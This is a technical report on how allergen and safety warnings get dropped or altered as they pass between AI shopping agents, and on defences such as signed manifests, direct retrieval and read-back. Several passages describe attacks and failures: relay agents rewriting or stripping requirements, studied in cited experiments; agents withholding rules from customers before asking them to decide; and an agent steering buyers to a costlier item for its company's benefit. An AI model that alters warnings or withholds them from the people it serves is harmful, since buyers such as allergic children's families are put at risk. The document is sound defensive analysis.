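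The last rule matters for assistants with little or no screen, such as smart speakers, which may not quietly turn the disclosure into an ordinary notice. Platforms must display ordinary notices too, but may put them in a temporary banner and let the buyer dismiss them.

These rules address most of the ways listed at the start that a warning can be lost. Keeping the text near its item stops the warning from being detached, and the ban on collapsing stops it from being hidden in a closed panel. The warning can also arrive early enough, because igrigorik built the change on a message list shared by search results, product lookups, carts and checkouts. The shopping agent can therefore receive the allergens while it is still comparing jars.

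The protocol also limits the role of language models at the end of a purchase. Unless the companies support an extension for delegated purchases, the buyer must review and place the order in a "trusted and deterministic" interface, meaning ordinary software that always shows the same data the same way.

The design had two earlier versions. The first made disclosures a separate message type, and the second added a yes-or-no flag to ordinary warnings. A separate type would have made it easier for software to check that each disclosure was complete. But the maintainers preferred to extend warnings because a platform that doesn't recognize the new field will still show the text, although it may let the buyer dismiss it.

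### Gaps in the disclosure rules

The allergens are listed in a sentence, so software can tell from `code` that the message concerns allergens but has to interpret the text to identify milk as one of them. The format is therefore only partly typed, and an agent that filters for a milk allergy could still misread the message. The rules also require platforms to display the content but do not expressly forbid them to reword it.

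The `path` field links a warning to its product, but the link breaks easily. In a catalogue response, `$.products[0]` means the first product in that list. If the shopping agent cuts forty products to three and copies the message without updating the number, the warning applies to whichever product is now first. Merchants may also leave `path` out, in which case the warning applies to the whole response. The maintainers considered making `path` compulsory for disclosures but decided that this would complicate the format too much.

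One disclosure can also cover several versions of a product. In igrigorik's catalogue example, almond butter and cashew butter share a single warning about tree nuts. That saves repetition, but someone who is allergic only to cashews can't tell from the warning which jar contains them. US package labels, by contrast, must name the specific nut.

A platform that can't display the allergens could be obliged to hand the buyer over to the merchant but have no link to use. Merchants must supply this link, `continue_url`, when they have flagged an order as needing the buyer's attention, but a disclosure alone doesn't flag it. For other open orders, the link is only recommended.

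A disclosure also doesn't pause the order, so a merchant that needs the buyer to acknowledge the warning has to combine the disclosure with a separate step.

### Shopify's disclosures and its own shop pages

Shopify stores warnings in a separate field and sends them to agents as Universal Commerce Protocol messages. It doesn't merge or shorten the messages. If a response contains twenty products with one disclosure each, the agent gets twenty messages, each pointing to its product.

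A public list of standard warnings gives each type a default title, text, symbol and place of application. Merchants can choose from four versions of the Proposition 65 warning and four choking warnings. The list has no type for allergens, so the almond butter merchant would have to write a custom disclosure.

A custom disclosure must have a title, but its text is optional, so a merchant could publish one containing only the words "Allergen information". Merchants can also edit the standard warnings. "Verbatim" therefore means that Shopify reproduces what the merchant saved, including any mistakes.

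Each disclosure also lists the countries or states where it applies. Shopify has no code for the EU as a whole, so a merchant selling across the EU has to list every member country and could easily miss one.

Shopify is much less strict about the merchant's own website. Merchants can set the closed panel described earlier to start open, but they can also move or remove it. The Universal Commerce Protocol would not allow a platform to show the same warning in a closed panel, so a buyer whose agent follows the protocol might see the allergens more clearly than someone visiting the website directly.

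This also weakens the protocol's fallback. Shopify shows disclosures by default on the product page and in the cart, but showing them at checkout requires an extra component available only on its Shopify Plus plan. Because `continue_url` is designed to let the buyer finish the checkout, an agent that correctly hands the buyer over could send them to a page without the warning.

### What OpenAI's specifications offer

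OpenAI's *Product feed schema* describes the product data that merchants can upload for ChatGPT. In the version available in late November 2026, the tables list eleven required fields, including title, description, price and country, as well as optional fields, but none is for warnings. Warnings are mentioned only in a closing note that warning and age-restriction fields "do not establish purchase restrictions". This suggests that some merchants' files contain such fields, but the note gives no rule for showing them to buyers.

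The almond butter merchant would have to put the allergens in the description. They would easily fit within its limit of about 5,000 characters, but the description is the text that a model is most likely to condense.

OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce*, as it stood in July 2026, lets a merchant return messages at checkout for ChatGPT to display to the customer. The guide gives the example of a Proposition 65 warning triggered by a California delivery address. The sample order that follows has a San Francisco address, but its list of messages is empty.

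A warning would have to be sent as an "info" message, since the only other kind is "error". Each info message must point to the part of the order it concerns, whereas the equivalent `path` in the Universal Commerce Protocol is optional. But the guide has no rule about where ChatGPT must place the message, and none against collapsing it. The message also arrives only after the buyer has chosen a product. Some of the most heavily regulated warnings shouldn't arise, because OpenAI bans age-restricted goods and prescription-only medicines.

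OpenAI's guide may describe an outdated version of the open standard behind this checkout. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* links to a revision dated April 17, 2026, while the guide covers a version from September 2025. A library for the standard in the Go programming language, listed on pkg.go.dev, includes a separate message type for warnings. It isn't clear from either source whether ChatGPT treats such messages differently.

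### Missing, wrong and unnecessary entries

In all these systems, the merchant fills in the warning. Shopify leaves legal responsibility for it with merchants, and the Universal Commerce Protocol requires the merchant to decide which disclosures apply to each buyer. Platforms display what they receive. This arrangement is sensible, since a platform can't know what else a factory processes, but it leaves nobody further along the chain well placed to notice a mistake.

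An optional field will often be empty. In DoorDash's *Pass-Through Catalog API Requirements*, for example, the "Legal Disclaimer" field is only "recommended". An empty field could mean the merchant checked and found nothing to declare, or that nobody filled it in. It could also mean an earlier agent removed the warning. Detecting that removal would require a signed list of warnings.

An agent that reads an empty allergen field as "no allergens" would put the child with the milk allergy at risk. In OpenAI's product feed, a blank return policy means "unspecified", and a merchant that refuses returns has to say so. Warning fields could work the same way, with one value for "checked, none apply" and a blank for "unknown". An agent that finds a blank could then tell the buyer that it has no allergen information for the jar.

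Wrong entries may do more damage than missing ones, because every agent in the chain will copy them and a buyer has little reason to doubt them. The risk is greatest when a merchant with thousands of old listings uses a model to extract warnings from its descriptions. If 5% of 20,000 extracted entries are wrong, 1,000 products have a wrong warning in a field that looks authoritative. Wang and colleagues recommend checks that recognize paraphrases, confidence scores, and leaving a field blank when the model is unsure. For allergens, a person should also compare the entry with the package.

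Merchants can avoid some omissions by declaring too much. Shopify calls over-disclosure "the safe default" because a missing warning hurts a merchant far more than an unnecessary one. That is true for merchants, but it leaves out the effect on buyers. Suppose a shop sells plain almond butter and a milk-chocolate version as two options of one product. Shopify stores disclosures for the product, not for each option, so both jars would get "Contains milk". The child's family would pass over a jar that might be suitable, and after a few such cases they might trust the warnings less. Listing the jars as separate products would solve this.

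The Universal Commerce Protocol takes the opposite approach, directing merchants to return only relevant disclosures. The two positions are easiest to reconcile if the choice depends on what is known about the product. Showing a milk warning is safer when nobody knows whether milk is present, but if the merchant knows that only the chocolate jar contains milk, a warning on both jars is imprecise.

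### Agents that never see the field

Many agents don't use these protocols and instead read the merchant's web page, as a person would. These agents don't receive the structured message, and what they find depends on how the page is built and how they read it.

In Shopify's sample code, the full text of a disclosure stays in the page's underlying code while the panel is closed, so an agent that reads the code can find it. An agent that works from pictures of the screen would see only the title unless it clicked to open the panel. If the title is "Allergen information", that agent would not learn which allergens are involved. A title such as "Contains almonds; may contain peanuts, milk and soy" fits within Shopify's 100-character limit and would be visible to both agents.

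A merchant can also repeat the allergens near the start of the product description, for agents that read little else. The copies must agree, because an agent that finds milk listed in one copy but not another may rely on the wrong one. The simplest way to keep them consistent is to generate the field, the panel and the sentence in the description from a single record, and to regenerate all three whenever the package label changes.

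## Verifying at the far end that nothing was dropped or changed

Pinned text and separate warning fields make losses less likely, but the buyer's assistant still can't detect whether an earlier agent removed or changed a warning. Computer scientists faced a similar problem decades ago when copying files.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a program that moves a file from one computer to another. The disk can misread the file, the software can miscopy it, and the network can lose part of it. Engineers could make every step more reliable, but the program would still have to compare the finished copy with the original, because no single step can detect the errors of the others. With that check in place, more reliable steps only reduce how often the program has to try again.

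"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that checked each packet of data as it traveled between gateway computers. Programmers assumed that these checks kept their files safe, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes and gradually corrupted source files of an operating system. The files' owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

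Chains of agents have the same weakness. Under *Message Signatures*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a company can sign each message so that the receiver can detect any change made in transit. This protects the connection from the merchant to the catalogue, and a similar signature could protect the next one. But both checks still pass when the catalogue agent removes the word "milk", because it does so between the two connections.

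To check a summarized warning, the last agent needs the merchant's own text as well as the summary, and a way to tell that the text is genuine and complete. It can't simply test for an exact match, as it could with a copied file, because even a good summary changes the wording.

### Building a signed manifest

A hash is a fingerprint that software computes from data. The widely used SHA-256 method turns text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another text with a matching hash.

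A hash doesn't show who computed it. An agent that rewrites a warning can compute a new hash for its version. A digital signature solves this with two linked keys, a private key that the merchant keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. The merchant's software signs data with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the data and the merchant's key, but only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes.

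A signed manifest uses both tools to protect a whole list of warnings. For the almond butter, it could work like this:

1. The merchant writes a separate record for each of the label's two sentences, with the exact text, its language, the jar's barcode number, the country where it applies and a version date.
2. Software puts each record into a standard form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, so that harmless differences in formatting don't change the hash.
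3. Software hashes each record.
4. The merchant lists both hashes in a manifest, along with the barcode number, the number of warnings (two), the version date and an expiry date.
5. The merchant signs the manifest. Agents may summarize the listing as they like, but they pass the manifest and the two records on untouched.
6. The last agent gets the public key from the merchant's website and checks the signature, the barcode number and the dates. It then hashes the records it received and compares them with the manifest.

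The barcode number stays correct when the shopping agent cuts forty products to three, which a position in a list would not.

Hashing saves no space for warnings this short. "Made in a facility that also processes peanuts, milk and soy." has 61 characters, three fewer than its hash, so the merchant could just as well sign the sentences themselves. Hashes are more useful for a long Medication Guide or a picture.

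The last agent must also check whose signature it has. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, notes that a valid signature doesn't establish, among other things, whether the signer had the authority to act or whether a permission is still current. A catalogue could validly sign its own shortened record of the jar. The last agent should reject the record because only the merchant's signature can authenticate the merchant's list.

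### What the comparison catches

| What happened in the chain | What the last agent finds |
| --- | --- |
| An agent changed "Contains: tree nuts" to "May contain traces of nuts" | The record's hash isn't in the manifest |
| An agent dropped the second sentence | The manifest lists two warnings, but only one arrived |
| An agent attached the warnings for a jar of cashew butter | The barcode number is wrong |
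| An agent edited the manifest so that it lists only one warning | The signature fails |
| An agent passed on last year's records and manifest | Everything matches, unless the manifest has expired |
| An agent removed the records and the manifest | There is nothing to check |

The last two rows need more than cryptography. If the factory starts processing sesame in March, February's manifest still has a valid signature. If manifests expire after 30 days, an agent could rely on the old list for up to a month. A shorter expiry period reduces that time but makes the merchant sign more often. Before the buyer orders a jar, the agent can ask the merchant for the date of the latest version.

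A missing manifest is harder to handle, because there is no signature to check. The agent should treat it like an empty warning field, as "unknown" rather than "none", and fetch the warnings from the merchant. If it can't get them, it should tell the buyer that the warnings are unknown. This rule works only if merchants with nothing to declare sign a manifest that lists zero warnings.

Until most merchants sign, this rule would produce so many "no information" notices that buyers would soon ignore them. The agent could reduce them by checking whether the merchant normally signs. If it does, a missing manifest suggests that the manifest was lost along the chain, and the agent should fetch it before going further. If the merchant never signs, the agent could hold the notice until the buyer shows interest in the product.

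### Signed checkouts in the Universal Commerce Protocol

UCP already has much of this scheme, but only for the checkout. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* connects UCP to AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents. Under the extension, the merchant signs the entire checkout, including any warnings in it, in a standard form. Removing any of the signed data makes the signature invalid. The platform must verify the signature before it presents the checkout to the buyer. Once the merchant and the platform have agreed to use the extension, neither may switch back to an unsigned checkout.

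According to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the buyer's approval includes a hash of the checkout that the merchant signed, so an approval for one version can't pass as an approval for another.

This would protect the almond butter's allergen message from the merchant's system to the platform's checkout software, but it leaves several gaps:

- The extension is optional. Unless both companies advertise it under exactly the same name, the checkout proceeds without these signatures.
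- It begins at the checkout, so a catalogue agent can still strip the allergens while the shopping agent is comparing jars.
- A checkout doesn't have to contain any messages, so one without allergens can have an equally valid signature.
- When the approval comes back, UCP tells the merchant to compare the order's identifier, totals and items with the current session, but doesn't mention warnings. If the merchant had added a warning without changing the price, it would also need to check that the approved hash belongs to its latest version.

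Old signatures can also become hard to verify. UCP recommends that companies replace their keys every 90 days, and they may delete an old public key after a changeover period of at least a week. But under the extension, companies are expected to keep approvals as evidence for months. Someone investigating an allergic reaction a year later might need an archived copy of the key.

Parts of this system are in use. In 2026, Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* described UCP checkout as live for eligible US merchants in Google's AI Mode and Gemini app, and AP2 as active. It isn't clear how many of those merchants sign their checkouts. In March 2026, Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent, which creates a signed record of what a buyer authorized. All of these signatures exist mainly to prevent and settle payment disputes, and they cover a warning only if it is part of the signed data.

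### What signing added in an experiment

In *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested signed manifests on artificial office tasks, such as granting access or approving a payment. (This is not the Chen who tested compaction.) One agent read a request with two mandatory requirements and wrote a handoff. Two other agents proposed settings, and a final agent combined their proposals into a decision.

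In the simplest version, the handoff listed the requirements in structured data and nothing checked the decision. In the manifest versions, the first agent quoted each requirement and translated it into a rule. Ordinary code then tested the decision against the rules and, if a second attempt also failed, stopped it from going ahead. The table shows how often the system went ahead with a decision that broke a requirement, using the small model Qwen3-8B on 48 tasks:

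| Condition | Structured data, no check | Unsigned manifest | Signed manifest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody interferes | 56% | 15% | 15% |
| A relay rewrites a requirement | 92% | 79% | 0% |
| Someone adds a false line to the request before signing | 79% | 42% | 38% |

Checking the decision in code accounted for all of the improvement when nobody interfered, and signing the manifest added nothing. When a relay rewrote a requirement, the unsigned manifest gave little protection because the code checked the decision against the forged version.

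The zero for the signed manifest follows from the design, since any alteration breaks the signature. But the system refused to act in 98% of those runs and completed no tasks correctly. A signature can show that a warning has changed but can't restore the original, so a shopping agent also needs somewhere to fetch it.

The bottom row is the most relevant to merchants. In all 18 runs where the signed system broke a requirement, the manifest was already wrong when the software signed it. Two other models did worse under the same attack, with violations in 64% and 97% of runs. Even without an attack, Qwen3-8B's manifests correctly captured only 85% of the requirements. When Chen and colleagues supplied a correct manifest instead, there were no violations, though they didn't test this under the false-line attack.

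The tasks tested whether agents obey requirements, not whether they display warnings, and larger models might extract requirements more accurately. Still, the results are another reason for a person to check any allergens a model extracts, because a mistake would reach the buyer with a valid signature.

### Alternatives to a manifest

The simplest alternative is to skip the chain. Once the assistant has settled on a jar, it can use the barcode number to request the warnings directly from the merchant. For a US prescription drug, it could read the label on DailyMed, a government website that publishes the labels companies submit. Fetching warnings for all forty jars would be slow and would reveal to many merchants what the buyer is considering, but fetching them for three finalists is quick and informs at most three merchants.

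Direct retrieval satisfies the end-to-end argument without new keys or standards, so it is a sensible default whenever the source is online. But a signed manifest works even when the agent can't reach the merchant, and it leaves evidence of what the merchant declared on a given date. An investigator could use that evidence to tell whether the merchant never mentioned milk or a later agent removed the warning.

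An agent could also compare copies that arrived by different routes. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) sent the same message over five routes and accepted the version whose hash a majority reported, without needing a signing key. An attacker never succeeded with control of two routes but always did with three, as expected under majority voting.

The method depends on the routes being independent, and routes run by the same provider can fail together. A buyer's assistant could collect the jar's record from several catalogues, but if they all shorten text with the same model, most might return the same wording, "shared facility". The method also assumes that the sender and receiver are honest.

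Some signatures remain valid when a reader sees only part of a document. *Quotable Signatures for Authenticating Shared Quotes* (2022) develops one for quotations, using a tree of hashes. Software hashes each sentence, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, which the author signs. To verify one sentence from a 16-sentence listing, a reader needs the sentence, the signature and four other hashes.

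A signature that remains valid for excerpts would let an agent prove that the merchant wrote "Contains: tree nuts". But the agent could also quote only "unsweetened" with a valid proof, so the signature can't show that every warning was included. Redactable signatures are closely related but must also keep the deleted text private. A scheme that also hid the deletion itself would be worse for warnings, because the buyer needs to know that something is missing.

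Content credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, attach a signed history to a photo, video or other file. Some cameras and image editors already write them. A merchant could use one to show that a photo of the jar's label hadn't been altered since it was signed, though not that the label was accurate. The credentials can disappear when a website converts the file or someone takes a screenshot, and they don't cover a new sentence that a model writes after reading the photo. The California law described earlier will restrict some large platforms from deliberately removing such data, but agents would still need a rule for files that arrive without it.

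A signed receipt records that a company's system received or accepted particular data. The Proposition 65 confirmations described earlier are a non-AI example, and AP2 requires a signed receipt when a merchant accepts or rejects an order. *PCM* (2026) proposes a broader system for messages between agents, in which a service that the sending agent can't control would record its actions, and the agent would attach the relevant records to its claims. The receiver would then mark each claim as proven, unproven or failed. If the shopping agent reported that a merchant listed no milk, the assistant could check whether the shopping agent had opened the listing.

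*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed manifests and a log for agents' requests to tools. Those manifests contain details such as the tool and the permitted scope, not product warnings. A similar public log of warning manifests could show when a merchant added an allergen to a warning or removed one.

### Read-back

Pilots repeat important instructions back to the air traffic controller, who listens for mistakes. Nurses who take a doctor's order by phone often write it down and read it back. In both cases, the person who gave the instruction checks the repetition, because they know what they meant. In the file transfer that Saltzer and colleagues described, the receiving computer likewise calculates a checksum from its copy and returns it to the sender for comparison.

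A shopping assistant could send the merchant the exact words it is about to show, such as "Contains tree nuts; made in a shared facility". The merchant's software would reply that the warning omits peanuts, milk and soy. This check could approve an accurate paraphrase, which a hash comparison would reject.

Read-back requires a reply before each display and reveals what the buyer is considering, which may include information about an allergy. It can also fail when the listener misses an error, as a busy air traffic controller may miss a pilot's mistake. Software doesn't get tired, but a merchant that wants the sale has a reason to write a lenient check. A regulator could reduce that risk by specifying which elements the check must cover.

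### Checking a translated or adapted warning

When the last agent translates a warning or adds an explanation, the hash no longer matches. For common languages, the merchant could avoid the problem by including approved translations in the manifest. For other languages and added explanations, a second model can compare the adapted text with the original before the buyer sees it.

The second model should answer a separate question about each warning element, as in a test of the whole chain. It must work from the merchant's signed text, not from an earlier agent's handoff. Chen and colleagues showed why when they used a model to approve or reject decisions. After a relay had rewritten a requirement, systems with this check still went ahead with violations in 52% of runs with Qwen3-8B, 83% with gpt-oss-20b and 94% with gemma-4-12b. The checking model had received the rewritten requirement, so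 a decision that followed it looked correct.

Models also make mistakes when they have the same information as a program. In 61 cases where Qwen3-8B's decision broke a requirement, ordinary code caught 79% and a checking model caught 59%. The checking model's false-alarm rate was also 43 percentage points higher, though that comparison used only 28 correct decisions. In tests by Lun and colleagues, an LLM judge blocked up to 44% of harmless outputs in one agent framework and none in another. In a third framework, the judge used 35 times as many tokens as the system without a judge.

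Neither study tested translated warnings, and a stronger model with narrow questions might do much better. How much errors matter depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose 20 of 1,000 translated warnings have lost an element, and the second model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the intact ones. It would catch 18 faulty warnings, miss 2, and flag about 29 intact ones.

The 29 false alarms matter less here than they would when measuring a loss rate, as long as the assistant responds to every flag by showing the buyer the merchant's original wording or an approved translation. A buyer who can't read either would need another attempt or a human translator.

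The two missed warnings are the larger worry. If the same model translates and checks, it may misread a word the same way both times and miss far more than 10% of its own errors. Checking with a different model makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ordinary code can help with the most dangerous details, for example by confirming that a Spanish text includes "leche" when the manifest lists milk. That check isn't enough on its own, because a text that says "sin leche" ("without milk") would also pass.

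### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can prove | Main cost | Whom one must trust | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct retrieval | What the source currently publishes | A request for each product, and the source must be online | The merchant or official register | Usable now where sources publish warnings |
| Signed manifest | That the warnings are the complete set the merchant signed | Managing keys, and every relay must pass the manifest on | The merchant | Specified for UCP checkouts; only an idea for product catalogues |
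| Comparing several routes | That most routes delivered the same text | Duplicate messages | The sender and a majority of the routes | Research prototype |
| Quotable signature | That the quoted words are the merchant's | Signing listings in a special form | The merchant | Proposed |
| Content credentials | Who signed a file, and whether it has changed since | Signing tools, and platforms that keep the data | The signer | In use for images and other media |
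| Signed receipt | That a system received or accepted certain data | Managing keys and storing records | Whoever signs the receipt | Specified for payments in AP2; broader uses proposed |
| Read-back | That the source approved the wording | A reply before each display, and some loss of privacy | The source's checking process | Routine in aviation and medicine; only an idea for product warnings |
| Second model | Nothing with certainty; it gives a judgement that the meaning survived | An extra model call, missed losses and false alarms | The checking model | In use for other checks; untested for this purpose |

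For the almond butter, retrieving the finalists' warnings directly would fix most of the problem. A signed manifest would add evidence for later disputes, and a second model is needed only if the assistant changes the wording.

### Objections to relying on signatures

The most basic objection is that a signature doesn't prove anyone displayed the warning. Saltzer and colleagues noted a similar gap in the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The network confirmed that it had delivered each message, but programmers found this of little use because they wanted to know whether the other computer had acted on the message.

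AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes its verified records as evidence of what the user and each company "saw". For warnings, that claim is too strong. The records are good evidence of what data the payment screen received, but the screen could receive the allergen message, show only the price, and produce the same signed approval.

AP2 does make display easier to verify in another way because, like UCP, it keeps language models out of the screen where the buyer approves a purchase. An auditor can therefore test how one version of the screen's software displays an allergen message and expect the same result for every buyer with the same device and settings.

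Another objection is that the merchant may sign an incomplete list. UCP uses a related check on domain names to confirm who published a technical definition, but according to its rules, that check "guarantees provenance, not trust". A manifest can make omissions harder if it has a line for each major allergen and the merchant must enter "ingredient", "possible trace", "absent" or "unknown". The merchant would then have to make a false statement to leave out milk.

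Chen and colleagues tested a program that compared the manifest with the original request and refused to sign if it found an uncovered requirement or another fault. It stopped every violation caused by the lines they inserted, but they had built its word lists partly from those same lines. It also refused between 11% and 46% of requests that nobody had tampered with, depending on the model, though some of those manifests were faulty. At these rates, a merchant with 20,000 listings would have to review about 2,200 to 9,200 by hand.

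Platforms may have no reason to check, and this is the hardest objection to answer with technology. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) illustrates the conflict of interest discussed earlier with an agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450 and picks the more expensive one because its company has a deal with the seller. Similarly, a platform that earns a commission on the almond butter loses money whenever a failed signature stops a sale.

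UCP requires platforms to verify signatures, but a merchant can't easily tell whether a platform does, because one that skips the check can still return a valid approval. Merchants or regulators could test this by sending a checkout with a deliberately broken signature, or one with an allergen removed from the warning after signing, and seeing whether the platform still offers the product for sale.

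## Getting the warning to a person when an agent shops or decides

Suppose the assistant has both sentences of the almond butter warning and has confirmed that they are the merchant's own. The parent can still miss them if the assistant puts them low on the screen or leaves them out of its message. If the assistant places the order by itself, there may be nobody to read them.

### Health disclaimers below the answer

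Google's AI Overviews are model-written summaries that appear above its search results. In February 2026 the *Guardian* reporter Andrew Gregory found that overviews on health topics showed no disclaimer until readers clicked "Show more". The disclaimer then appeared below all the extra advice, in smaller, lighter type. It advised readers to consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis, and added that "AI responses may include mistakes". The story, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, doesn't include the number of searches behind this finding.

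Google didn't dispute where the disclaimer appeared or how it looked. A spokesperson said the overviews often mention seeking medical attention in the summary itself, "when appropriate".

Sonali Sharma, a Stanford researcher, told the *Guardian* that a summary at the top of the page reassures people and discourages them from reading further. Shopping has the same problem. If an assistant gives the price and reviews first and puts the allergen information behind "Show more", a parent who likes the price has little reason to click.

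Google had removed overviews for two searches about liver tests in January after complaints about misleading content, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). No later change to the health disclaimer has surfaced. In October, Schwartz reported in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (2026) that some overviews about films and shows had lost their "AI Overview" label on desktop computers but not on phones. Schwartz suspected a bug. A company that checks its warnings on only one kind of device could miss a similar fault.

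### How often models add medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) had earlier studied whether models write disclaimers at all, in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They submitted 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each, to models released from 2022 to 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer said that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice, so "See your doctor" didn't count.

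For questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It added disclaimers to 81% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions, which are among the riskiest.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 27% of its answers on mammograms, 69% on chest X-rays and 26% on skin images. A simple average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%, which would still be a decline, but a much smaller one.

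Newer studies report very different rates, mostly because they count different things. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025 (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). The largest and most recent measurement, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), covers 35,055 answers from 41 models about 19 mental health cases.

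| Study | States that the AI isn't qualified | Advises seeing a professional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharma and colleagues, questions to 2025 models | 0.97% | Not counted |
| Reis and colleagues | Not reported separately | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues | 11% | 85% |

How a study defines a disclaimer greatly affects the result for Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers, while Reis and colleagues found that 89% of its answers explicitly or urgently referred the patient to a professional.

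The 85% may be too high. In a sample that human reviewers also checked, Flathers and colleagues' LLM judge found advice to see a professional in 85% of answers, while the reviewers found it in 74%. The reviewers also agreed poorly with each other (α = 0.39). Disclaimers about the AI itself varied widely by model. Twenty-one models included one in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. The rate showed no clear trend from older to newer models.

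GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 81% of its mental health answers in Sharma and colleagues' study, but to only 12% of its answers to patients in Flathers and colleagues' study. The questions and counting rules evidently affect the rate a great deal, so it is risky to infer a trend by comparing studies. Results for images are equally mixed. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o added disclaimers to 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, on low back pain, the disclaimer rate was 82.8% for text tasks and 28% for image tasks.

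Flathers and colleagues wrote each case in three ways, as a patient, a caregiver or a clinician might phrase it. Models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers but 66% of answers to clinicians, whose questions read like terse medical notes. If an assistant condensed a parent's question into similar notes before passing it to a medical agent, the second agent might treat the parent as a doctor and leave out the advice to see a professional. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

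### Warnings about the AI and warnings about the product

All these disclaimers concern the AI's own advice, whereas the almond butter warning comes from a source. A model can write "I'm not a doctor" without reading anything, but it must receive the text "may contain milk" to repeat it reliably. The disclaimer rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models pass on a label.

A general caution can even hide the loss of a specific warning, because it sounds responsible. "Please check the label for allergens" gives the parent no sign that this jar is a problem, so an audit shouldn't count it as the milk warning. The findings about placement transfer better, because a buyer can overlook either kind of text at the bottom of a closed panel.

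### What an agent knows and what it passes on

An agent can also have relevant information but not share it when asking the user to decide. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, studied this in simulated customer service, with a language model playing the customer. They compared agents that had to use a "think" tool before every step, which let them write notes the customer couldn't see, with agents that didn't have the tool.

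In one example, a customer wanted to remove a garden hose from an order that hadn't shipped, but the shop could cancel only whole orders. The agent without the tool explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. The agent with the tool just asked the customer to confirm the cancellation and give a reason, and the customer did both.

Li and colleagues present this as a gap between private reasoning and communication. But the private note they print lists the customer's requests and the details to confirm, and doesn't mention the rule about whole orders. The example therefore shows that the agent failed to pass on a rule from its instructions, but not necessarily that it had noticed the rule.

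Requiring private notes lowered the success rate in 10 of 15 comparisons across five models and three settings (a shop, an airline and a phone assistant). GPT-4.1's rate fell from 73.3% to 65.5% in the shop but rose from 44.0% to 52.0% at the airline.

To test whether missing information caused failures, the researchers took 214 pairs of runs on the same tasks with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each pair had a failed run with private notes and a successful run without them. They found the last point where the customer had a decision to make before the agent first changed an order or booking, rewrote the agent's message there, and reran the rest. The first column below covers only runs whose first change had been wrong:

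| What the researchers added to the message | First change corrected | Task completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra words with no new information | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| Content from the failed run's private notes | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| The missing information, from a successful run without notes | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Content from the private notes of a successful run | 16.4% | 25.6% |

Adding the missing information led to nearly twice as many corrections as adding padding, but barely changed how many tasks succeeded, so something else must have caused most of the failures. In DeepSeek's shop runs, fewer tasks succeeded with the added information than with padding (12% against 26%).

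In the second row, showing the customer the agent's notes worked about as well as padding. The notes should have helped if failing agents had usually written down the crucial fact and not shared it, so many of the notes probably lacked the fact or buried it. Asking an assistant to reveal its reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for showing the warning.

Agents most often failed to correct a customer's misunderstanding or to mention a rule that limited the customer's choices. An instruction to share such facts before asking for a decision raised the success rate of agents with private notes from 52.3% to 57.6% for GPT-4o and from 59.2% to 62.6% for DeepSeek.

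Although these were shop rules and simulated customers, an allergen warning matters at the same point, which for the almond butter is when the assistant asks the parent, "Shall I order it?" The assistant's software could block that question until it had attached the jar's warning from the data. That would be more dependable than instructing the model to include the warning, because ordinary code would insert it whatever the model wrote.

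### Notice to an agent

When an assistant buys something without asking, the merchant may argue that telling the assistant was enough. The law often supports this argument when the agent is human. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US law, a business can notify a person by notifying an agent who has, or appears to have, authority to receive the notice. If a fact matters to the agent's duties and the agent knows it or has reason to know it, the principal (the person the agent acts for) is generally treated as knowing it too.

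If a parent sends a nanny to buy food that is safe for the child, and the shopkeeper warns the nanny about traces of milk, a court could treat the parent as having known, even if the nanny never mentioned it. Otherwise, people could avoid unwelcome information by sending someone else to collect it. This rule has exceptions, notably when the agent is working against the principal.

Software fits this rule badly. Riedl and Desai explain that legal agency requires both sides to agree to the relationship. The agent must put the principal's interests first, and can face financial or even criminal penalties for misconduct. A program can't agree to anything or pay damages, and the company behind it may have its own interests. Riedl and Desai focus on authority and loyalty, not notice, but their points weaken the case for treating an assistant like a nanny. Assuming that an agent will pass on what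 it learns is fairer when the agent has a duty to do so and something to lose.

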